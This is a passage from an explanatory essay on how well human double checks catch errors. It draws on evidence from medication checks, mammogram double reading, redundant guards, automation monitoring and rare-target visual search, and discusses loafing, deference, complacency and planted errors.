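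The share of errors that two equally good checkers both miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors. Here the square is 0.181 and the variance is 0.141, which add up to the 0.321 above, allowing for rounding. The product rule is right only when every error is equally hard to catch, so that the variance is zero.

Some errors are much harder to catch than others. In the radiotherapy charts described earlier, physicists caught 92% of one kind of planted error and none of another. A second physicist would have had few errors of the first kind left to find and might also have missed every error of the second kind.

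Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment by Harris and Chaney in which experienced inspectors at an electronics plant repeatedly examined the same products. The inspectors found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about 15% more on each of the next two, which left a quarter undetected. If the inspections had been independent, the second would have added about 25%. Further inspections were much less effective, and after the sixth the inspectors found essentially nothing new. They knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks in routine work to do worse.

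Two checks can catch more than the product rule predicts if the checkers find different errors hard. In the morphine exercise in Lausanne, pairs of doctors were better at noticing the allergy and pairs of nurses were better at noticing the expired bottle. For those two errors alone, and assuming the pairs worked separately, one pair of each kind would together catch about 85%, slightly more than the 83% the product rule predicts. Two pairs of doctors would catch 82% and two pairs of nurses 81%. The mixed team's advantage is small, but it shows that a second checker who is no better than the first can still be more useful than one who finds the same errors hard.

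### Common-cause errors

ISMP classifies errors as endogenous or exogenous. An endogenous error arises within one person, from a random lapse such as miscalculating a dose. An exogenous error comes from the person's surroundings, such as a confusing label or a badly presented order. An independent double check is likely to catch an endogenous error, because a second person will rarely repeat someone else's random lapse. ISMP expects double checks to catch fewer exogenous errors, even when the checkers share no information, because whatever misled the first person is often still there when the second one looks.

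A common-cause error is one whose source affects both checkers alike. Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders in 2020 was one, because the people who approved it shared a misunderstanding of the payment software.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the idea with someone who checks their own tax return. If they add up a column of figures from top to bottom twice, they may well repeat a slip. Adding from bottom to top the second time makes that less likely, but if they wrote a 3 that looks like an 8, they may misread it both times. Waiting a day before repeating the work helps with the arithmetic, because they will have forgotten the first calculation. It helps little with an ambiguous instruction on the tax form, which they will probably interpret the same way again.

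The handbook also gives an example in which a technician calibrates three instruments in a nuclear plant using one set of test equipment. If the technician had an independent 1% chance of getting each instrument wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But a mistake in setting up the test equipment throws off all three, and Swain and Guttmann put the chance of that mistake at 1%. They assume that the technician will adjust the first instrument without suspicion, but that nine times in ten, having to adjust the second will prompt another look at the equipment. That leaves a 0.1% chance that all three instruments end up wrong, a thousand times the independent figure. The percentages are judgements, not measurements, but even if they were off by a factor of ten, the setup mistake would still cause most of the cases in which all three are wrong.

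Whether an error is endogenous or exogenous in ISMP's sense depends on whose work we are looking at. In the earlier paracetamol example, a doctor who pressed the wrong key made an endogenous error. For the two nurses who later check the dose, the same error is exogenous because it is already in the order they work from. Checking separately helps little when both people start from the same faulty document. A second doctor, working from the child's weight, might catch the mistake.

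A hospital can therefore check one item many times and another not at all. ISMP gives the example of a cancer patient's body surface area, which staff use to calculate chemotherapy doses. The prescriber might calculate it, the electronic record recalculate it, a nurse practitioner confirm it and several pharmacists check it again, while nobody verifies that the patient is due for this drug on this day of the treatment cycle. Moving one person to verify the drug and day would probably prevent more errors than adding another calculation.

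### What happens to independence at work

Checks that are designed to be independent often stop being independent when the two people doing them know each other. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an inspector had to look up how tightly to turn a bolt, then watch over the assembler's shoulder as the assembler tightened it with a wrench that had a built-in meter. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler for the setting instead of looking it up. The assembler then tightened the bolt while watching the inspector instead of the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. Swain and Guttmann would normally assume that this kind of inspection catches 90% of errors, but an analyst who assumed that here would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

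Nurses do something similar, according to Westbrook's 2021 observational study of medicine checks at a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for most medicines. It set out each step and barred nurses from giving each other details of the medicine before or during the check.

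The policy applied to 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent double check on 36 of them (1.0%), a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete double check or none on the other 231 (6.5%). Observers classed a check as primed if one nurse gave the other information at any step, so the category ranges from a single remark to reading out the whole answer.

A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared what they had given with the patient's chart. The reviewer counted as an error any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. This broad definition helps explain the very high error rates in the table. The odds ratios are adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances. A ratio below 1 means fewer errors with a double check.

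| Hospital policy | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Where the hospital required a double check, the study found no clear benefit, and no clear reduction in how serious the errors could have been (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.65 to 1.15). We would expect roughly this result if the second nurse almost always missed whatever the first had missed, which is complete dependence in THERP's terms.

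The result is less decisive than it looks, though. Few nurses skipped the required check, so the comparison group was small and the interval is wide enough to include a one-third reduction in the odds of an error. That group also included incomplete double checks, in which a second nurse may have done much of the checking. Nurses may also have skipped the check mainly when they judged a dose to be simple, and the statistical adjustment would only partly correct for that.

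We can't tell from the study whether independent checks work. The observers saw only 43 independent checks across 5,140 doses, so the researchers had to combine them with the primed checks.

The optional checks are evidence against priming, the obvious explanation for why the required checks did so little. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it, and only seven of those checks were independent. The optional checks were just as primed as the required ones, yet the doses they checked had fewer and less serious errors. Most of the difference came from wrong doses, at 17.3 per 100 with a double check and 29.0 without.

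Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, which suggests that some asked because they were unsure. A nurse who has a specific doubt may look harder, and may tell the colleague what to look at. But nurses who asked for a check may also have been more careful in general, or less rushed. They were less likely to be multitasking, and although the analysis adjusted for that, it couldn't adjust for conscientiousness. Separating these explanations would require a trial that randomly assigned optional checks, which would be awkward to design because an assigned check is no longer optional.

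Better training might not make independent checks much more common. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and having no colleague available made nurses less likely to follow double-checking rules. So did crowded medication rooms, where it must also be hard not to overhear a colleague's answer. They also warn that a record of a completed double check doesn't show that the check was independent.

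### Hiding the first result from the second checker

Breast cancer screening is a much larger test of procedural independence. In many European programmes, two specialists, called readers, examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Software can either show the second reader the first one's decision or hide it (blinding). The two readers can work hours apart without speaking, unlike two nurses at a medicine trolley.

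*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres in England. For about a third of them, the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. So some second readers apparently went along with a recall they would not have made themselves.

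When the first reader had not recalled a woman, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. First readers recall only about one woman in twenty, so a recall stands out, while a decision not to recall is what the second reader would expect anyway. A second check can add detection only where the first reader has missed a cancer. In England, seeing the first reader's decision seems to have influenced second readers mainly when the first reader had recalled the woman, where it could do least harm to detection.

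The results for whole screenings fit this. Screening caught 82.4% of cancers with blinding and 82.6% without, counting "interval" cancers, which appeared within three years of a clear result, as missed. Blinding was associated with fewer unnecessary recalls. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when not. English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group, a step called arbitration. If the second reader simply copies the first reader's decision to recall, there is no disagreement, so usually no one gets the chance to overrule it.

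Cooper and colleagues caution that most centres used only one of the two methods, so other differences between centres may have affected the results. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though first readers had no earlier decision to see under either method. The six centres that used both methods showed a similar fall in recalls, which makes it more likely that blinding was at least part of the cause.

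The same records allow a rough test of whether blinded readers are statistically independent. Women whose second reader was blinded had 4,123 cancers, including interval cancers. First readers caught 74% of these and second readers 78%, so if their misses were independent, the two together would have caught 94%. Screening detected 81%. Second readers caught 96% of the cancers that first readers had caught, but only 27% of those that first readers had missed. Without blinding, second readers caught 29% of the cancers that first readers had missed.

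These percentages, calculated from the published counts, exaggerate the dependence between readers. Some interval cancers started growing after the screening, so no reader could have seen them, and arbitration may have dismissed others that one reader had flagged. But even if we assume that half of the interval cancers were invisible and exclude them, second readers caught only about 43% of the visible cancers that first readers had missed. Blinding stops one reader from influencing the other, but both can still miss the same tumour because it is faint.

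Dutch evidence is more favourable to blinding. A study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, cited by Cooper and colleagues, covered about 87,000 screenings. The programme caught 83.1% of cancers with blinding and 75.5% without, but blinding also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. Dutch second readers, unlike English ones, may have been swayed by a colleague's decision not to recall.

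The two programmes also handled disagreement differently. In the Dutch study, either reader alone could recall a woman, so an extra cancer found by a blinded second reader always counted. When a third reader retrospectively settled the disagreements, detection fell to 76% with blinding and 72.7% without, because the third reader dismissed some of the cancers that only one reader had seen. The remaining difference between blinded and unblinded reading was too small to rule out chance.

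## Shared responsibility: whether a second checker makes people less careful

Hiding the first reader's decision keeps it from influencing the second, but both readers still know that a colleague will look at the same mammogram, which might make each of them less careful. The Children's Hospital Association argues that an independent double check could therefore make a hospital less safe. It says the case for redundancy comes from purely technical systems, where a pump, for example, doesn't perform worse when it has a backup.

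### Loafing, trust, deference and reliance

Social loafing, the loss of effort on shared tasks, also happens outside hospitals. People pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly when others join in. According to a 1993 review by Karau and Williams, loafing increases when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when one person's work merely duplicates another's.

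Suppose Ben checks a dose that Anna prepared and lets an error through. He may have skimmed because nobody would ever know whose miss it was, which is social loafing, or because Anna is nearly always right, which is trust in a competent colleague. Or he may have looked carefully and noticed the wrong dose, but let Anna talk him out of it, perhaps because she is senior to him. More effort from Ben would not have helped in this last case, which is deference.

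Anna might also have left the arithmetic to Ben because she knew he would redo it. This can be a sensible way to divide work, provided Ben knows the arithmetic is his job and doesn't skip it on the assumption that Anna has done it.

A ward could discourage loafing by recording what each nurse catches, but a junior nurse who has already spotted the error needs a safe way to object. Researchers don't always distinguish these causes. Karau and Williams say a partner's good performance increases loafing, so their use of the term includes some of what most people would call trust. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, uses the term even more broadly, to include people who mindlessly follow a machine's recommendations.

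### When a second check lowers total detection

In the earlier example, Anna caught 30 of 50 errors and Ben caught 8 of the 20 she missed, for a total of 38. Suppose Anna would have caught 35 if she had been checking alone, but eased off because she knew Ben would follow. Having a second checker then adds only three to the number of errors caught, even though Ben caught eight. If Anna eases off further and catches only 25, and Ben again catches 8, they catch 33 together, two fewer than Anna would have caught alone.

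Let *d* be Anna's detection rate alone, *d′* her rate when she knows that someone will check after her, and *m* Ben's marginal catch. The second check lowers total detection when:

- *d* − *d′* > (1 − *d′*) × *m*

A second check backfires only if it makes the first person miss more additional errors than the second person catches. Ben catches 16% of all errors in both cases. Anna misses an additional 10% of all errors in the first case, so the check helps, and an additional 20% in the second, so it backfires. The ward can't tell the two cases apart by counting Ben's catches, because some of them are errors that Anna would have caught herself.

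If Ben makes less effort, his check may add nothing, but that can't undo what Anna has caught. The two of them catch fewer errors than Anna would alone only if she makes less effort or Ben talks her out of a correct suspicion. Some first checkers do seem to make less effort, as the early-career nurses did in the 2026 nurse trial.

When two people check work at the same time, both can become less careful. If each would catch 70% of errors alone and their misses are independent, the pair does worse than one person alone only if each person's catch rate falls below about 45%.

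### Pairs watching the same machine

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested whether two-person crews using automation in an aviation task made fewer errors than people using it alone. It measured omission errors, where someone fails to respond to a problem because the automation didn't flag it, and commission errors, where someone follows a wrong automated instruction although other instruments contradict it. Crews and individuals were equally likely to make either kind. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

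The study didn't measure how much monitoring each person did, so loafing is only one possible explanation. Another is that both crew members trusted the same faulty device.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured monitoring directly. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and supervised an automatic system that reported the state of 144 reaction chambers, one after another. To verify a report, they had to open two raw data readings. Some participants worked alone, while others were told that a crewmate at the next workstation was supervising the same system and that only the team's result would count.

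People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, and members of a pair each checked 85. Between them, the members of a typical pair checked 125 different reports. If both had checked as many as people working alone and chosen reports independently, they would have covered about 137, so the drop in effort eliminated roughly half of the coverage that the second checker should have added.

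Cymek, Jahn and Manzey go further and conclude that loafing can cancel the gain completely, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. But with so few pairs, that result is also compatible with a useful advantage. The trend over time is more worrying. Pairs were ahead for about the first eight minutes, but most of their advantage disappeared as people working alone began to check more and members of pairs began to check less.

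The automation never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured effort but not detection. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) added failures for participants to find. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined score was no better than that of one person working alone.

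Losing a quarter of each person's detections isn't usually enough to eliminate a pair's advantage over a lone worker. If the pair's misses were independent, the pair would still do better unless the lone worker found more than 89% of the failures. So either people working alone were already very good at the task, members of a pair tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest advantage.

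### One inspector after another

Most second checks happen in sequence. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested a sequence in which a robot went first. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where people looked and for how long. About half the students worked alone. The rest received boards on which a robot arm appeared to have already marked the defects. The marks were scripted to be perfect for the first three quarters of the session and then to leave five defects unmarked.

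People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. The human check therefore had a marginal catch of about 66%, although the solo results suggest that 85% was possible. Together, the robot and a slightly inattentive person would still have found about 98% of all the defects, assuming that the person left the robot's correct marks in place, compared with about 80% for people working alone.

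It isn't clear that the participants were loafing. Both groups uncovered about the same area, spent about the same time and said they had tried hard. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that people working after the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. But those people had just watched the robot mark 72 defects out of 72, so they had good reason to trust it. They also had less practice at finding defects unaided. Another group that worked after the robot but expected individual scores would have helped separate loafing from the other explanations.

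The results are more encouraging when both inspectors are human. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. The first experiment had 60 participants, and neither inspector in a pair saw the other's marks. Members of pairs searched for as long as people working alone and found at least as many targets. Each block of images contained nine targets, of which a lone inspector found 3.6 on average and a pair found 6.4. The product rule, applied to the solo results, predicts 5.7 for a pair. Pairs also raised more false alarms, but only about three in 320 images.

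In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the gap between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the last block, the marks stopped, as if a reliable partner had suddenly tired. Second inspectors then found 3.1 of the nine targets, about as many as people working alone (3.2). Including the first inspectors' finds, the pairs found 6.1 targets.

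Two earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), which Cymek summarises, did find loafing when one person checked after another. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who could see the results of a highly reliable partner checked substantially less and missed more defects. Second checkers who couldn't see those results did not cut back, and neither did first checkers in either experiment. The pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

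Cymek suspects that the other tasks caused the difference, since a busy person has more reason to save effort on a check that someone else has already done. This is only a plausible guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways. If it is right, a nurse with several patients waiting is more likely to loaf than a radiologist reading mammograms in a quiet room.

The second check did not backfire in any of these sequential experiments, which fits the condition above, because the first checkers kept up their effort. However, the partners were strangers, and neither outranked the other. The early-career nurses in the 2026 trial are a reason not to assume that first checkers on a ward would also keep up their effort.

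### What nurses report

Deference is hard to study with students who have never met, so most of the evidence comes from asking staff. Cymek cites interview studies that linked double-checking medicines to a risk of reduced responsibility and a tendency to defer to authority. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses might hesitate to question a dose that a senior nurse has prepared. If a junior nurse doubts the dose but accepts the senior's reassurance, the ward doesn't benefit from the check, even though the junior has done the difficult part.

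Nurses have also told interviewers that a double check makes people feel less responsible because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals to find out how common such views were. Of these nurses, 49% agreed that a double check means shared responsibility. Fifteen percent said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, while 30% said some of their colleagues did.

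Both figures can be accurate, since a whole ward may know of one careless colleague. People may also be reluctant to admit that they rely on others, or may not notice it. But 66% said they were particularly vigilant when a medicine required a double check, because they took the requirement as a sign that the drug was dangerous. Requiring a double check may therefore make some nurses less careful and others more careful, and a survey of beliefs can't show which effect is larger.

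### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards can backfire, and Ghaffarzadegan later simulated them in *How a System Backfires*. First, a new component can add a new way for the whole system to fail. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers. Second, guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to act. Third, an organisation that feels well protected may take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

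To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that one guard working alone is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each guard. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the danger that extra guards weaken security mostly disappears. The table shows both versions, assuming that guards act independently and one effective guard is enough.

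| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Two guards do better than one in both columns, so even Sagan's pessimistic version is an argument against large groups of checkers, not against a second one. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because people experienced in securing such sites post many guards. That is weak support, since hospitals adopted double-checking just as confidently without testing it. Bunn's stronger point is that nobody had published data on how much guards shirk. Another critic, Apostolakis, doubted that guards are redundant, because one guard may not be able to do the job alone.

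Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives the shirking from people's incentives. Each checker chooses how carefully to look, weighing the effort against a punishment that the whole team suffers if an error gets past everyone. With more checkers, any one person's miss is less likely to matter, so everyone looks less carefully. If π is a checker's miss rate and *c*(π) is the cost of the effort needed to achieve it, adding a checker reduces the errors that everyone misses only when:

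- π × *c″*(π) / |*c′*(π)| > 1

An extra checker helps the team only if, for each 1% rise in a checker's miss rate, the effort needed to be slightly more careful falls by more than 1%. If it falls by less, the extra checker makes the team worse.

Exactly at the threshold, an extra checker doesn't change the share of errors the team misses. A team is at the threshold if every minute of looking takes the same effort and removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. The team then spends the same total time looking, however many people share it. For example, if one checker working alone would miss 25% of errors, two checkers would each miss 50%, and together they would still miss 25%.

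Shirking played a smaller role in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation. Shirking alone wasted guards without making the site less secure, but it worsened the damage from infiltrators. Like Sagan's and Cheng's results, this one depends on assumptions about guards' behaviour that nobody had measured.

### Making each person's work visible

In Cheng's model, the whole team takes the punishment and nobody learns who missed the error. The usual response to loafing is to name the person responsible for each check and measure how well each person does it.

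Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, tested the effect of measuring individual performance on 46 people monitoring a simulated chemical plant. One group worked alone, another shared the monitoring with a crewmate, and a third shared it but expected their individual performance to be tracked and reported back to them. People who shared the task without that expectation checked less than either of the other groups and were more prone to miss failures.

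Cymek's 2018 experiments compared the combined performance of pairs with the performance of people working alone. When participants expected individual feedback, each partner monitored about as much and found about as many failures as someone working alone, and the pairs then did better than individuals. This is good evidence that loafing caused much of the original loss, because the feedback came only after the experiment and so couldn't have taught anyone to check better.

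Telling people they are accountable may not be enough to make them careful, though. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

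A double signature records who checked a dose, but not how well either person checks. If a wrong dose reaches a patient, the hospital can find out who signed, but most misses cause no visible harm and are never discovered. Nurses therefore have much less reason to expect feedback than Cymek's participants had. Individual measurement also addresses only loafing, because a nurse who defers to a senior colleague might still score well when tested alone.

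All of these tests of accountability used simulations, and the chemical-plant studies measured the effect of expecting feedback once, not of receiving it for months. Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage to study guards, but he warned that guards who know a test is under way are likely to shirk less than usual.

A hospital can also make one nurse clearly responsible by dropping the second check. According to Schwappach and colleagues, O'Connell and colleagues studied a hospital that did this. The nurses had strongly opposed the change, but a year and a half later they welcomed it and said that checking alone made them feel more accountable. The surveys recorded how the nurses felt, so they don't show whether the nurses made fewer errors.

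## Complacency: checking when errors are rare

Complacency means checking a person or system too little because it is usually right. It can happen even when the checker has no colleague to rely on. If the last few hundred items were correct, the next one probably will be too, so examining it closely feels like a waste of time.

People also use "complacency" for fatigue, habituation to warnings and automation bias, but these have different causes and need different remedies. A tired checker needs rest whether errors are rare or common. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study of baggage screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high, dropping by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on. Breaks generally improve performance on tasks that need sustained attention.

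Complacency develops when the work being checked is usually right. It differs from habituation to warnings, in which people dismiss a warning because so many earlier ones were false. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, describes this "cry-wolf" effect in baggage screening, where operators who get many false alarms from a machine may start to ignore its alarms.

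Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because a display reports a fire, even though the other instruments show it running normally. A complacent pilot would more typically fail to notice a fire that the display had missed.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is wrong and a checker catches 70% of the errors. The checker will then catch an error about once in every 1,430 items (0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007).

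If one item in 1,000 contains an error, a person who checks 50 items a day and catches 70% of errors would catch one about every 29 working days and miss one about every 67. Luck makes this experience even less informative, because the checker has a 37% chance of catching nothing in any given 29 days. Someone who approved every item unread would be right 99.9% of the time, and few people would notice the difference.

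False alarms may also discourage careful checking. If the checker objects to 1% of the correct items, there will be about 14 false alarms for every error caught.

Rates this low occur in important work. In North America, about three or four women in every 1,000 screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The hospital pharmacists in Cina's study, by contrast, found an error about once every 35 doses.

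The calculation also assumes that the checker catches 70% of errors however rare they are. Experiments on visual search suggest that this share falls as errors become rarer.

### Missing what seldom appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

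Other researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when the targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

The smartphone game Airport Scanner provided data on much rarer targets. Players searched X-ray images of bags for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The research paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, draws on millions of searches, so chance can't explain the gap. But players may also have been less sure what the rarest items looked like,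 so the misses may reflect poor learning as well as inattention.

Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped selected mammograms into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may account for about half of the cancers screening misses. That estimate could be too high, because the radiologists in the test also knew they were being tested and that no patient would be called back.

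Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Searchers may give up sooner, demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, or look in less useful places. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler explanation, that people get bored and think about something else.

Dewis and colleagues analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for the others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search. They missed more targets when they had been daydreaming, and after accounting for this, the rarity of the targets explained little more. The researchers still think that rarity has some direct effect, because their statistical models often performed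 almost equally well and many earlier studies point to other causes. They assigned people at random to rare or common targets, but couldn't assign them to daydream. Someone who didn't care about the task might both daydream and miss targets, without one causing the other.

Whatever the cause, telling people to be more thorough doesn't seem to be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed: showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, making them wait before answering, and splitting each image in half. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still did worse on rare targets than on common ones. One study found that using two searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect, and another found that it didn't.

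The effect did disappear when participants were told to pick the object that looked most like a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. They then found rare targets just as often as common ones. But they had to pick an object in every image, including the great majority that contained no target. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back.

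### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Research on complacency with automation began with pilots, who have to do other things while watching systems that rarely fail. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first empirical evidence that complacency makes people miss failures.

Forty people used a flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose system varied. But when watching the system was their only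 task, participants detected failures very well, whether its reliability varied or not.

The second result suggests that people neglect a reliable machine mainly when other work competes for their attention. This fits Cymek's suspicion that checkers loaf more when they are busy. A test in which reviewers only review may therefore overestimate how well they will do when they also have other work.

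Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought this research together with work on automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure complacency. They argued that the two overlap, because someone who follows a machine's wrong instruction has often paid too little attention to the evidence against it. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. A reviewer who never opens the supporting documents needs a reason or a reminder to do so, while one who reads them and still defers to the machine needs help weighing the evidence.

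### When trusting a reliable source is reasonable

A reviewer who checks less as the work gets better may be right to do so. Let *e* be the chance that an item is wrong, *d* the checker's detection rate, *H* the harm that catching the error would prevent and *c* the cost of checking. Checking the item is worthwhile when:

- *e* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose each check costs £2 in staff time, 1 item in 1,000 contains an error, and the reviewer catches 70% of errors. The organisation then spends about £2,860 for each error caught. That is worth paying if a typical error costs £50,000, but not if it costs £500. If the error rate falls to 1 in 10,000, each catch costs about £28,600, and the reviewer should check fewer items and concentrate on those where an error would cost most.

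*Attention and Complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) argues that missing a failure is not enough to call someone complacent. Even an ideal monitor who has several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often a person should have looked and show that the person looked less often.

This objection weakens the 1993 result, because people whose automation varied in reliability had more reason to watch it. But sensible trust can't easily explain the whole difference, because the group with constant reliability included people whose automation was poor throughout, and they also had good reason to watch it.

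Reviewers can also go wrong by trusting a source on too little evidence. Suppose a checker who catches 70% of errors finds none in 100 items. The checker can then be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 4%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000, the checker would have to find no errors in about 4,300 items, and most people would probably relax long before that.

Past reliability is also a poor guide if the source has changed. A supplier may replace its billing software, or a new clerk may take over from an experienced one. A reviewer who has stopped checking can't notice that errors have become more common, so it makes sense to keep checking a random sample even when the average item isn't worth checking.

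Openly checking a random sample is also better than skimming everything. If a reviewer properly examines a random 30% of items and catches 70% of the errors in them, they will catch about 21% of all errors, and the organisation will know that nobody examined the other items. A reviewer who skims every item might catch no more errors, but will sign off on all the items as if they had been properly examined.

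### Planting errors

If people miss errors because they hardly ever see one, an organisation can plant some. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes in detail. Software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without the added picture; otherwise, staff search the bag.

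Checkers find errors much more often when an organisation plants some. If 1 in every 1,000 items contains a real error, a checker who catches 70% of errors will find one about every 1,430 items. If the organisation plants errors in another 20 of every 1,000 items, and the checker catches the same share of those, the checker will find one about every 68 items. The organisation can also use the planted errors to measure how well each person is checking, because real errors are too rare for that.

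Most of the evidence that planting errors improves detection comes from laboratories. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of images in which targets were common, and telling people after each image whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues spread planted targets through the whole task instead. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68.0% of the real targets without planted targets and 75.6% with them, and false alarms didn't increase significantly. But few people mistake a similar letter such as L for a T, so false alarms were unlikely to increase much in this task. It is much easier to mistake a legitimate payment for a suspicious one.

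Planting helped only with the kinds of target that Becker and colleagues planted. When every planted target was a T, people got better at finding real Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in the later experiment may explain this, as people looked first at letters that resembled the most frequently planted target and didn't inspect more letters overall. This is also some evidence against mind wandering as the main reason people miss rare targets, since any planted target should interrupt a daydream.

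An organisation that plants only familiar errors may therefore not improve detection of new kinds of error. Becker and colleagues also planted targets far more often than airports do, in a sixth to a quarter of all displays. The improvement they found, about eight percentage points, may be more than an airport could expect from planting threats in 3% of bags.

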